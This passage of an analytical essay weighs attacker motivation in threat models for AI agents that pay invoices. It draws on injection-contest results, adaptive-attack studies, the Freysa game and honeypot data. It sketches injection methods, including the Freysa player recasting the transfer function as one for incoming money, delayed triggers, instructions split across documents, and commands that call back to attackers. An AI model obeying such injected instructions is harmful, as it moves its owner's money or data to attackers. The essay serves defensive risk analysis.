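Attackers will switch to a weaker agent only if it also gives them what they want. For a thief, $1,000 from one firm is as good as $1,000 from another. But a spy who wants a particular company's plans gains nothing by hijacking a different company's agent, so hardening the first company's agent is more likely to change the spy's method than the target. If other ways in are easy, protecting the model could therefore leave the chance of a serious loss almost unchanged for high-value deployments.

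Little direct evidence shows that better-protected agents have driven attackers to stolen credentials. The closest parallel is the rise in fraudulent use of account numbers after chip cards came into use, though other causes contributed to that rise. The theft of Drift's access tokens is not a clear example, because nothing in the public record shows that the intruders had tried prompt injection first. They may have preferred the easier method from the start.

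Displacement seems most likely for thieves who attack firms one at a time, already have a working attack and do not care whose money they take. They face few of the obstacles that kept displacement partial in the studies of street crime. Some will still find the next firm's agent just as resistant, or decide that ordinary fraud pays better.

### What switching between models reveals

A contest with fixed targets rules out most displacement. A contestant who can't hijack the payments agent with an invoice isn't allowed to phone the bookkeeper, steal a token or attack another firm instead. The organisers would record the same drop in attempts whether an attacker gave up or turned to another crime. Measuring displacement also requires comparing attackers' behaviour before and after somebody hardens a target, whereas a contest usually tests each model as it stands.

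Like thieves, contestants in the Arena could switch targets, moving between models and tasks whenever they liked. They made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, and 12,000 on Opus 4.5, as we would expect if people left the strong model for easier ones. But the totals can't show who switched or why, and contestants may have stayed with Gemini 2.5 Pro because they had found an attack they could reuse across its tasks.

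The number of people who attacked each model is even less informative. Most models drew between 130 and 160 of the 464 contestants, so the average person tried only about four of the 13. The organisers gave the models random names, listed them alphabetically and preselected the first on each person's list. An even spread of attackers may therefore reflect the random starting point more than the contestants' choices. An attacker choosing between real products would know their names and might have heard which ones were easy to hijack.

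Contestants in the Arena could also switch models with a click and attempt the same task for the same potential reward. A thief who moves to another firm has to repeat the preparation and hope that the new agent controls as much money. The contest shows how readily people can carry an attack from one model to another when both are provided, but it doesn't show how many thieves would do so when switching takes work and the reward may be smaller.

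## How much weight a threat model should give to motivation

A contest can't show how many thieves will attack a particular agent, but the agent's owner still has to decide how much protection to buy. An owner who expects no attacks may buy too little, while one who prepares for a spy agency may waste money or give up useful features. Security analysts treat the attacker's motivation in three main ways. Some ignore it and design for the strongest plausible attacker, some score it alongside skill and opportunity, and some use the payoffs to work out what an attacker would choose.

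### Designing for the strongest attacker

The case for ignoring motivation is that owners can find out what their agent can do, but not who wants to misuse it. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) apply this reasoning in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They assume an attacker controls the model completely, then ask how much damage that attacker could still do. Their preferred defence is a small program outside the model that blocks any action the agent proposes that the user's request does not authorise.

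One study compared defences on 13 simulated tasks. An attacker who adapted over a campaign of up to 25 attempts always beat the defences that relied on warning the model or detecting injected text. The strictest program running outside the model let an unauthorised action through in 8% of these campaigns, and in 23% when the attacker controlled the model, but none of those actions was severe. With that program in place, the agent still completed 98% of ordinary tasks.

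The simulated failures of the other defences are weak evidence, because Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that such defences weaken with every attempt, which their own test on a real model contradicted. The outside program's results depend less on that assumption. When they ran two small open-weight models behind the program, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, and the program let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%.

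Planners outside computing use similar reasoning. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe methods the US military uses to assess how infrastructure would cope with the worst attack an enemy is capable of making. These methods don't require analysts to guess whether the enemy intends to make that attack.

The main objection is cost. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* examines the extra trillion dollars the United States spent on domestic security in the decade after the 11 September 2001 attacks. It accuses officials of "probability neglect", planning for worst cases without asking how likely they were. By its estimate, the added measures would have to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks every year to justify their cost.

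It's also hard to call an attacker "plausible" without judging their motives. A corner shop owner who leaves spy agencies out of the shop's threat model, for example, is assuming that those agencies don't want to rob it. The approach works best for protections that have few drawbacks whoever the attacker is, such as a limit on what an agent may pay.

### Scoring motive

Under NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, organisations judge the likelihood of a deliberate attack from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. They estimate how likely the attack is to start within a stated period, such as six months, and how likely it is to do harm once started. They then combine the two estimates, but the guide's risk model doesn't specify a formula.

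The results look more like probabilities than they are. NIST explains in a footnote, quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, that its "likelihood" is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement. Although the explanation is NIST's own, the FAIR Institute has a reason to stress it, because it promotes a rival method that expresses risk in money.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives a formula for estimating the likelihood of an attack. Assessors rate eight factors from 0 to 9 and take the average. Four factors describe the attackers (skill, motive, opportunity and the size of the group), and four describe the weakness, such as how easy it is to discover. Motive scores 1 for little or no reward, 4 for a possible reward and 9 for a high one. An average below 3 counts as low likelihood, and 6 or more counts as high.

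Motive makes little difference to this average. Raising its score from lowest to highest adds exactly one point. In OWASP's worked example, the likelihood is 4.375, or medium, and it would stay medium whatever the motive score. Averaging also handles an extreme case badly. If an attack offered almost no reward but every other factor scored 9, the average would be 8, and the attack would be rated highly likely even though hardly anyone wanted to make it.

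OWASP lets assessors change the weights and advises them to score the worst-case group of attackers, which brings its method closer to designing for the strongest attacker. Scores like these are a quick way to sort a long list of weaknesses. They are much less useful for deciding whether a protection is worth $2,000 a year, because a score of 4.375 doesn't correspond to any number of attacks or dollars.

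### The trouble with multiplying

Many analysts instead define risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. If nobody wants to attack, the threat is zero and so is the risk.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that this formula can misdirect spending because it treats an intelligent opponent's choices as fixed probabilities. One of his criticisms is that the factors may be correlated. Suppose that criminals attack 10% of firms each year and that 10% of firms have an agent they could easily hijack. If criminals choose targets at random, they easily hijack agents at 1% of firms. If they can test agents first and attack only the weak ones, they easily hijack agents at 10% of firms. Threat and vulnerability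 are both 10% in each case, so the formula gives the same answer even though the risk differs tenfold.

Brown and Cox show that averages can point to the wrong weakness. In their invented data, elite and ordinary attackers each use two kinds of attack.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
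| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do about twice as well with attack B as with attack A, and A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who sees only the totals would protect against A. If that protection makes everyone switch to B, a larger share of each group's attacks will succeed. The same could happen with contest results. If the best contestants concentrate on hiding instructions in emails and beginners prefer web pages, email will look like the agent's weaker point even if both groups would do better with web pages.

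Attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, a terrorist can choose attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one attack and prevent 900,000 of its deaths, or split the defence and prevent 800,000 of the deaths from whichever attack occurs. If the terrorist knows only these odds, B is the better choice, and defending against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, splitting the defence saves more, 576,000 on average.

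The estimates can also change the attacks if attackers learn of them. One attacker might avoid the attack that the defender considers most likely, making the forecast wrong, and another might copy the attack that the defender thinks most likely to succeed, making the forecast come true.

Ezell, one of the analysts whose work Brown and Cox criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown the alternatives would work beyond toy examples. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

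Their answer on counterexamples is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. The multiplication follows from ordinary probability theory if vulnerability means the chance of success for the people who would actually attack. Errors arise when an analyst uses one average for different kinds of attacker, or keeps the old numbers after changing the defences. Analysts can avoid some of these errors by treating each kind of attacker separately and then varying the estimates.

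### Working out what an attacker would choose

Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences. Stackelberg security games work this way. As Kim, Choo and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), the defender first commits to a plan for dividing limited protection among several targets. The attacker observes the plan and attacks whichever target offers the highest payoff.

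Suppose a firm has a payments agent worth $9,000 to a thief and an ordering agent worth $3,000. Its one reviewer can watch only one agent at a time, and a thief gets nothing from an agent under review. If the reviewer always watches the payments agent, the thief takes $3,000 from the other. If the reviewer divides the time equally, the thief attacks the payments agent and gains $4,500 on average. The best plan is to watch the payments agent 75% of the time, at moments the thief can't predict. The thief then gains an average of $2,250 from attacking either agent, and a thief who could earn more elsewhere has no reason to attack.

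US authorities have used such games to schedule air marshals, coastguard patrols and patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Kim and colleagues propose using them to decide where to send people who test AI systems, but acknowledge that the games assume a very strong adversary. It is reasonable to assume, as a precaution, that a spy agency knows the reviewer's schedule, but a prankster is unlikely to know it.

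*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) collects broader objections to game theory. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows what the other believes and that opponents calculate perfectly. It also tends to lead to pessimistic and expensive defences, because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible.

Adversarial risk analysis keeps the assumption that attackers respond to payoffs but treats those payoffs as uncertain. The analyst describes a range of possible attacker goals, resources and beliefs. A computer draws many simulated attackers from that range and works out the best choice for each. The share who choose a given attack is its estimated probability.

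For the payments agent, the analyst could start from the criminal's break-even chance of success, below which an attempt isn't worth making. Suppose this break-even chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 5%, depending on the criminal's costs and other opportunities. If criminals believe that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, only the one in ten whose break-even chance is below 0.5% will attack, so the analyst would put the probability of attack at 10%.

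*Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents the method as a way to fix the weaknesses of both game theory and conventional risk analysis, and cites Brown and Cox among the critics of the latter. The method addresses part of their criticism because its attacker responds to the defence, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. Banks and colleagues say the probability of each attack is the hardest input to obtain, and the 10% above comes entirely from an assumed range.

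Brown and Cox recommend listing every probability consistent with what the defender knows, instead of settling on one, and then choosing the defence whose worst result over that list is the least bad. This is safer if the list is short, but when almost any probability is possible, it comes close to planning for the worst case. An owner can often avoid the dispute by asking which probabilities would change the decision.

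### A payments agent, worked through

Consider a small firm whose agent pays invoices. For each class of attacker, the expected loss in a year is

a × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × L

where a is the probability that somebody in the class attacks the firm that year, n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each attempt succeeds, and L is the loss if at least one does. The part in square brackets is the repeated-attempt formula, which gives the chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

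The table sets p to 0.5%, the published rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The other inputs are invented.

| | Hobbyist | Profit-seeking criminal | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of attacking in a year (assumed) | 50% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Attempts (assumed) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one success | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
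| Loss if an attack succeeds (assumed) | $200 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss in a year | $5 | $788 | $99 |

Under the repeated-attempt formula, the same 0.5% success rate per attempt gives the criminal a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. A small change in the rate also matters. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.6% of the time when it used tools and 1.1% when it operated a screen. At 1.1%, the criminal's chance over 100 attempts would be 67%.

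The expected losses add up to about $890 a year. Hobbyists are the most likely to attack but contribute almost nothing, and the state-backed group contributes $99 although it would almost certainly succeed if it tried. The criminal accounts for 88% of the total, so the result depends mainly on how motivated criminals are. It also depends on whether the attempts are independent.

### When attempts are not independent

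Repeating the same request can help an attacker, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model. By the stricter of two measures, none succeeded on one try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, that chance would be about 0.7%, and a test that tried each of the 50 requests once would find no successes about 70% of the time.

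That calculation is valid only if all requests are equally hard, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the repeated-attempt formula can fail when difficulty varies or attackers adapt. In the Arena, contestants made about 320 attempts per task against Opus 4.5. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect about seven of the 37 tasks to withstand every attempt, but 24 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but many of those 24 tasks were probably much harder than average.

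For the payments agent, this could make the risk much lower than the formula suggests. Suppose one agent in ten can be hijacked, with a 5% chance per attempt, and the other nine never can. The average chance per attempt is still 0.5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen agent is hijacked is about 10% after 100 attempts and stays at 10% after 1,000. An attacker who keeps rewording one idea may face the same limit, since an agent that recognises the idea will keep refusing it.

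Adaptation has the opposite effect. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker first tried a fixed injection on 1,024 web-browsing tasks, then revised it after each failure, up to 64 attempts in total. The table compares the results for four of the seven models with the formula's predictions based on the first attempt.

| Model | First attempt | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Observed within 64 attempts |
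|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The prediction is more than twice the observed rate for Sonnet 5 and a third of the observed rate for Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 evidently resisted every attempt on many tasks, whereas the revised injections must have worked far better than the originals against Kimi K2. Neither error can be detected from the first attempt's success rate. The observed rates also combine attacks meant to change only an agent's answer with attacks meant to make it take an action that changes something, such as making a payment. Against Sonnet 5, attacks seeking such an action succeeded on 8% of tasks, compared with 41% for attacks seeking only to change the answer.

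Once an attacker has a working attack, the number of attempts hardly matters. If we assume that the attack has a 50% chance of working on the firm's agent, in line with the Arena's reruns on Claude and GPT models, the expected loss from the criminal rises from $788 to $1,000, even with a single attempt. Reuse has a larger effect across many firms. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms with the same agent can't rely on good years at some firms to offset bad years at others, because a single attack could reach them all.

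The 0.5% also applies only to the kinds of attack that somebody tested. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) examined nine collections of injection tests and found that 13% of possible pairings of attack features appeared in none of them. An attacker could, for example, plant an instruction that stays inactive until the user asks to pay an invoice, or spread one instruction over several documents. A state-backed group with months to work could try such combinations, so a contest's average may be a poor guide to its chance of success.

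### When motivation changes the decision

Suppose the firm can make the agent pay only accounts that an employee has approved in advance. Assume this rule costs $2,000 a year in extra work and prevents 80% of the expected loss from every class of attacker. The rule is then worth having if the expected loss exceeds $2,500 a year, so an expected loss of $890 doesn't justify it.

Better estimates of hobbyists' motivation wouldn't change the decision. Even if a hobbyist were certain to attack, the expected loss would rise by only $5. A better estimate of the criminal's motivation could change it. If the probability of a criminal attack were 40% instead of 10%, the expected loss would be about $3,260, and the rule would save more than it cost. The decision changes at about 30%, so the firm needs to know only whether the true probability is likely to be above that, and doesn't need to distinguish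 8% from 12%.

That threshold depends on how well the attacks work. If criminals have a reusable attack with a 50% chance of success, the threshold falls to 24%. If only one agent in ten can be hijacked, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is only about $2,000 even if a criminal is certain to attack, so the rule never pays for itself. Testing the agent would then be more useful than studying criminals.

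A rare, very large loss can make up most of the expected loss. If the same agent worked at a bank, a state-backed group might be able to cause a $50 million loss, with an assumed probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. With the other figures unchanged, that group would contribute almost $50,000 of expected loss, or 98% of the total. The criminal could never contribute more than $8,000, however motivated.

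If the approval rule still cost $2,000, the bank should adopt it unless it was confident that the annual probability of a state-backed attack was below about 1 in 29,000. Few people could claim to know that, so the bank can ignore motivation and design for the strongest attacker. But if the rule cost $20,000 because the bank made more payments, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,000. The rule would then be worth adopting if the probability was 1 in 1,000, but not if it was 1 in 10,000.

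Past incidents can't settle that question. If each bank had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack each year, 100 similar banks would have a 37% chance of going ten years without one. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 90%, so ten years without an attack would favour the lower rate but leave the higher one quite possible. The estimate of motivation therefore matters most in cases like this, where the evidence for it is weakest.

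The bank could instead cap the agent's losses at $1 million, which would cut the state-backed group's contribution by 98%, however likely the group was to attack. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the contribution would fall from almost $50,000 to about $1,000, and at 1 in 10,000, from about $5,000 to about $100. This is the best practical argument for designing around what an attacker could do. But many harmful actions, such as leaking customers' records, have no natural cap.

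Expected losses can also understate how much a rare disaster matters. The small firm's 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million adds only $99 a year to its expected losses. The firm could absorb a $100 bill every year, but losing $1 million might close it, so its owner could reasonably pay more than $99 a year to avoid the risk.

### Whether low motivation will last

The strongest reason to count on attackers' low motivation is that protection costs money now, while the attacks may never come. Proofpoint observes that deceiving people still works well for criminals, so they have little reason to change methods soon. An owner who waits can buy better defences later. Since NIST's method ties each estimate to a stated period, an owner can rely on today's low motivation for six months and then reassess it.

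There is also a formal argument for accepting some attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a race in which a defender and an attacker look for the same weakness. The defender can spend enough to make the attacker give up, but when finding weaknesses is expensive compared with the losses from attacks, it is cheapest to spend less and accept some successful attacks.

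The same model shows how fast the attacker's lack of interest can disappear. The attacker makes no effort if

m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, μ is the rate at which the defender repairs them after a break-in, v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time that the weakness stays usable, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds the weakness, and c is the cost of that effort. Suppose that the two sides are exactly equal, so the defender has just enough protection and sees no attacks. If v × r ÷ c then grows to k times its old value, the chance that the attacker wins the race becomes 1 − 1 ÷ √k.

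A 20% increase gives the attacker a 9% chance of winning. If the agent becomes twice as valuable and searching costs half as much, k is 4 and the chance is 50%. The model is highly simplified, with one attacker who can see how well the defender is prepared. But it explains why a record without attacks is poor evidence of a safety margin, since a defender far above the threshold and one exactly on it would both have seen no attacks.

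A more valuable agent also raises both the chance of an attack and the loss from one. If the small firm doubles its agent's payment limit, a criminal could gain twice as much and the firm could lose $40,000. The break-even chances of success would then range from 0% to 2.5%, so 20% of the imaginary criminals would attack instead of 10%. Doubling both the probability and the loss raises the criminal's contribution fourfold, from $788 to about $3,150, and the approval rule becomes worth buying. An owner who updated only the size of the loss would get about $1,580 and wrongly leave the agent unprotected.

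Cheaper attacks have a similar effect on the probability of attack. If the costs and risks of attacking halved, the break-even chances would halve too, even with the same payment limit. The owner might not notice, because cheaper attack tools appear on other people's computers. Majumdar and Chavan point out that learning from incidents can prevent a repeat but not the first harm. If a working attack spreads quickly, many owners may have that first incident in the same week.

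Whether an owner can reasonably wait therefore depends on what the first successful attack would cost and how quickly the owner could respond. The small firm could lose $20,000 to a criminal and start requiring approved accounts the next day, so waiting is a reasonable risk if it can survive the loss. The bank could lose $50 million before it learned anyone was interested in attacking it. For an owner who waits, a planned increase in the agent's payment limit is a better time to reconsider than a first theft, because the owner knows the date in advance.

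## Tests that come closer to real attackers

A bank may be unable to estimate how likely a state-backed attack is, but it can buy a better test of what such an attack would do. Several test designs each correct one weakness of ordinary contests, but none corrects them all, and some make a test more realistic in one respect and less realistic in another.

| Premise | Design that improves on a contest | Main cost | What it still misses |
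|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and effort | Vetted professionals who work for months | Wages, so owners can seldom repeat the test | Ideas that nobody in a small team has |
| Access | Attacks on live systems with their normal protections | Possible damage to data and services | Methods that the law forbids testers to use |
| Choice of target | Decoys that strangers attack uninvited | Little money, but a lot of work to make them convincing | Attackers who research their victims |
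| Payoff | Large bounties and games for real money | The prizes | The fear of punishment |

### Bounties and criminal earnings

Bounties on production agents, such as IPI Black, give testers access closer to that of real attackers because the agents keep the safeguards they have when customers use them. Whether testers also put in enough effort depends on how much the bounties pay.

If a bounty hunter has a chance s of finding a weakness and the search takes time worth c, a reward of B makes the search worthwhile when sB > c. Suppose three months of work is worth $30,000 to the hunter and has a 20% chance of success. The reward would have to exceed $150,000. With a $20,000 reward, a 20% chance is worth only $4,000, which pays for about 12 days of work. If nobody claims the smaller bounty, it may be because nobody worked on the agent for longer than 12 days.

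A thief earns more with each additional victim, whereas a bounty hunter is paid once for each weakness. In the earlier invoice example, a successful theft brings in $1,000 and each attempt costs $40, including the expected punishment. If the attack works half the time, the thief makes an average of $460 per firm targeted and would earn more than a $20,000 bounty after 44 firms. If mail filters, bank checks and an unreliable accomplice cut the overall chance of success to 7.5%, the average profit falls to $35 per firm, and the thief would have to target 572 firms to earn more than the bounty.

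A bounty can therefore compete with ordinary theft while costing much less than the losses it might prevent. It can't compete with the largest crimes, such as the $20 million ransom a law firm paid, but for most hunters it doesn't have to, because they wouldn't rob anyone for any amount of money. Criminal earnings matter mainly because they indicate how long a thief would keep searching, and a bounty has to motivate hunters to search as long.

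Even a generous bounty leaves out the later steps of a theft, such as getting the payment past the bank. Hunters also choose what to work on, so they may overlook flaws that attackers would exploit.

### Games for real money

In November 2024, players competed to take cryptocurrency from Freysa, an AI agent instructed never to give it away. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) describes the terms. The first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each one, so it doubled about every 90 messages. The organisers put 70% of the fees into the prize.

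After 481 failed attempts, one player persuaded Freysa that its function for approving transfers also handled incoming money. The player then offered a $100 donation, and when Freysa called the function to accept it, it paid out the whole pool of $47,316. That was more than five times the largest individual winnings in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest.

Freysa was closer to a real theft than most contests because the hijack moved real money and every failed attempt cost the attacker money. By the end, a message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. A careless attempt was not worth that price, because a player needed about a 0.95% chance of winning to break even.

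The fees also discouraged persistence. The 195 players made 482 attempts, or about 2.5 each, compared with almost 600 each in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Charging for attempts makes the decision to attack more realistic, but it gives weaker evidence that the agent can resist attack, since a thief who can practise on a private copy pays very little for each draft. A larger crowd isn't necessarily more persistent. A later game drew more than 75 times as many participants as Freysa and more than 130 times as many prompts, according to figures from the company Stormrae reported by The Defiant, but that is still only about four attempts per person.

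Willison (2026) describes a free challenge with a similar problem, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. At the Arena's 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5, that many attempts would have produced about 30 leaks. The newer model may be more resistant, but people averaged only three attempts each, which gave most of them little chance to refine an attack, and the secret may have been harder to extract than the average Arena task.

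### Professionals who imitate particular attackers

Banks already buy tests that last longer than any of these games. *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), describes a method for these tests, modelled on the earlier British scheme CBEST. An intelligence company studies who might attack the bank, what they want and how they work. It also looks for things that would help an attacker, such as employees' passwords or software with known flaws.

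The company turns this research into attack scenarios based on real cases, and the bank selects at least three. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the secrecy of information. Testers then carry them out on live systems over at least 12 weeks. Only a small group at the bank knows about the test, so the staff who defend its systems respond as they would to a real attack.

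The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for some firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that these firms must undergo a test at least every three years. According to the ECB's supervisory guide (2025), DORA's rules take precedence over TIBER-EU.

For a payments agent, the main advantage would be that testers could use more methods. The ECB's framework covers people and procedures as well as technology, so testers could deceive the bookkeeper by telephone or look for a stolen access token. They would learn whether an attacker needs to hijack the agent at all, which a contest limited to planted text cannot test.

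Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. This lets the bank learn how its later defences would perform. The ECB justifies the help by arguing that a real attacker might have had months to prepare. But if testers reach the payments agent only because the bank let them into its network, their success does not show how likely an outsider is to get that far. The framework requires a record of every leg-up, so readers can take the help into account.

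A 12-week test by four testers, at an assumed $1,500 a day each, would cost $360,000, more than IPI Black's whole prize pool. Spread over three years, that is $120,000 a year, more than twice the expected loss from state-backed attackers in the earlier bank example. The test could still be worthwhile if it covered several important systems. A developer could also pay for one test of an agent that thousands of firms use, but that test would not cover the tools and permissions that each firm adds.

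Twelve weeks of skilled work also does not replace a crowd. One contestant in the Arena wrote every attack in the most widely reusable family, and a team of four might not include anyone who would have thought of them.

### Decoys for uninvited attackers

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system with no legitimate users. Attackers find it themselves, pursue their own goals and risk real punishment. Decoys are the only design considered here whose subjects have not agreed to take part.

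For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Over 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 870 requests per decoy per day, a kind of rate that public incident reports cannot provide.

However, the rate counts all requests, not just attacks. About 79% of requests only asked for information about the server or its models, and some visitors were probably legitimate researchers scanning the internet. One address sent 63,690 requests, or 22% of the total. The busiest decoy received almost eight times as many requests as the quietest, so an owner could not reliably predict attacks on another system from one decoy's rate.

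Some visitors did attack, trying to read password files, install software that mines cryptocurrency, or alter a model so that it would ask users for bitcoin. A few tried to use the model as an agent by giving it tools to read and write files.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the security company Wiz, provides evidence closer to indirect prompt injection. Wiz ran decoys based on several popular programs for building agents, and concluded that attackers had sent instructions meant to make an agent run a command. The attackers could not see the agent's reply, so they had the command contact an address they controlled. That contact showed them that the attack had worked, and was a crude substitute for the feedback that contest organisers provide.

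Wiz inferred the instructions from the programs that ran afterwards rather than capturing them directly. It also sells protection against such attacks. Still, it seems clear that the intruders wanted the computer's processing power, because successful sessions ended with mining software. That power could be worth stealing even if the agent had no access to money or private documents.

Decoys may also show when criminals become interested in agents, though the evidence so far is inconsistent. In late 2025, GreyNoise set up fake versions of the servers that connect agents to tools. Strangers found each one within days, but nobody tried an attack designed for such servers. Techzine reports that another company's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that made money from unauthorised access. Attackers' interest may have grown quickly, or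 the two companies may have used different decoys and defined attacks differently.

A simple decoy is cheap and safe but easy to recognise. Elzer and colleagues put no language model behind theirs, partly so that intruders could not take over the machine. Many visitors asked it to do simple arithmetic or reverse a string of letters, which would help them tell whether a real model was answering. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attackers' own AI agents can also recognise decoys and avoid them. The recorded attacks may therefore come disproportionately from careless attackers.

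Decoys are least useful for studying attackers who choose a victim in advance. A group that wants one bank's plans has no reason to attack an invented firm. The bank could place a decoy inside its own network, but it would learn only about intruders who had already got in.

Decoys and contests would be more informative together. An owner could list the techniques volunteers found, then record which techniques strangers used on decoys over the following year. This would directly measure what share of mass attackers' methods the volunteers had found, although it would reveal little about targeted attackers.

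### Counting methods instead of successes

More attempts and larger prizes can also produce many copies of the same attack. In the retraining experiment described earlier, 7,132 successful attacks produced a weaker defence than 4,282 did, which is the clearest evidence that this duplication matters. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the attacks with two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a language model to write injections. They reward the model when an injection works, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

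Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer and broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, compared with RL-Hammer's 33.39%. But in the worst case, the copy of the model retrained on PISmith's attacks failed on eight more of the 40 test tasks than the copy retrained on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method, but the gaps in all three were only one or two tasks. The study is good evidence that more successes do not guarantee a better defence, but much weaker evidence that they usually lead to a worse one.

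The likely explanation is that each injection that works on a task counts as a success, while a method is the underlying idea. One idea, such as pretending that the user's request is already complete, can succeed on hundreds of tasks. Both tools encouraged variety, but they measured it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

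PIPETTE therefore gives its automated attacker a bonus for new methods. One language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, and a statistical procedure reduces the descriptions to a smaller set of methods. Another model then scores how well the known methods explain a new injection, from 0 to 1. The bonus is

success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A rewording that known methods explain almost completely, with a score of 0.95, earns a bonus of 0.05. A successful injection with a score of 0.1 earns 0.9. A strange injection that fails earns nothing, so the tool cannot collect the bonus by writing nonsense.

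The bonus seems to widen the search. In a test of how well each system's attack methods explained a separate set of attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's scored about 0.20 and PIPETTE's about 0.60. Three models retrained with PIPETTE were tested against attackers who kept revising their injections, and the attackers succeeded on no more than 10% of tasks against any of them. PIPETTE also trains the agent differently, so the bonus alone cannot explain that result.

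Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, also attributes the loss of variety to rewarding only success. After 12 rounds, the attacker scored 0.496 on a measure of retained variety against a fixed defender and 0.891 against one that kept learning. Contestants usually attack fixed models. If people behave like Tava's automated attacker, updating the models during a contest would delay the loss of variety, though a learning defender did not prevent it in the experiment.

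Organisers could pay human contestants in full for a new method and much less for reusing it. The person who wrote 63 similar attacks in the Arena would then have earned more by looking for a second method. Organisers could also track how many new methods appeared each week. If new methods were still appearing steadily near the end of the contest, that would suggest more remained to be found, even if the attack success rate was low.

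Such a contest would need more judging, because contestants would have a reason to present old tricks as new. According to CSET (2024), judges at the DEF CON conference's 2024 red-teaming event spent the whole weekend assessing reports by hand, and participants had to show that a flaw was statistically likely to recur instead of submitting a single lucky prompt.

Rewarding volunteers for new methods strengthens the claim that an agent resists attacks, because the volunteers then cover more of the attacks somebody might try. But it also makes them even less like criminals, who tend to reuse whatever works.

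### What lawful tests cannot reproduce

Testers who have permission to attack don't face the decision that the test is supposed to imitate, which is whether to commit a crime. A professional can copy a thief's methods for months without ever deciding to rob anyone, and hiring former offenders would add experience but not a current intent to commit crimes. Decoys avoid this problem because they attract real attackers, but their owners cannot let a crime run its full course. If a decoy held real customers' money, its owner would be risking it without their consent.

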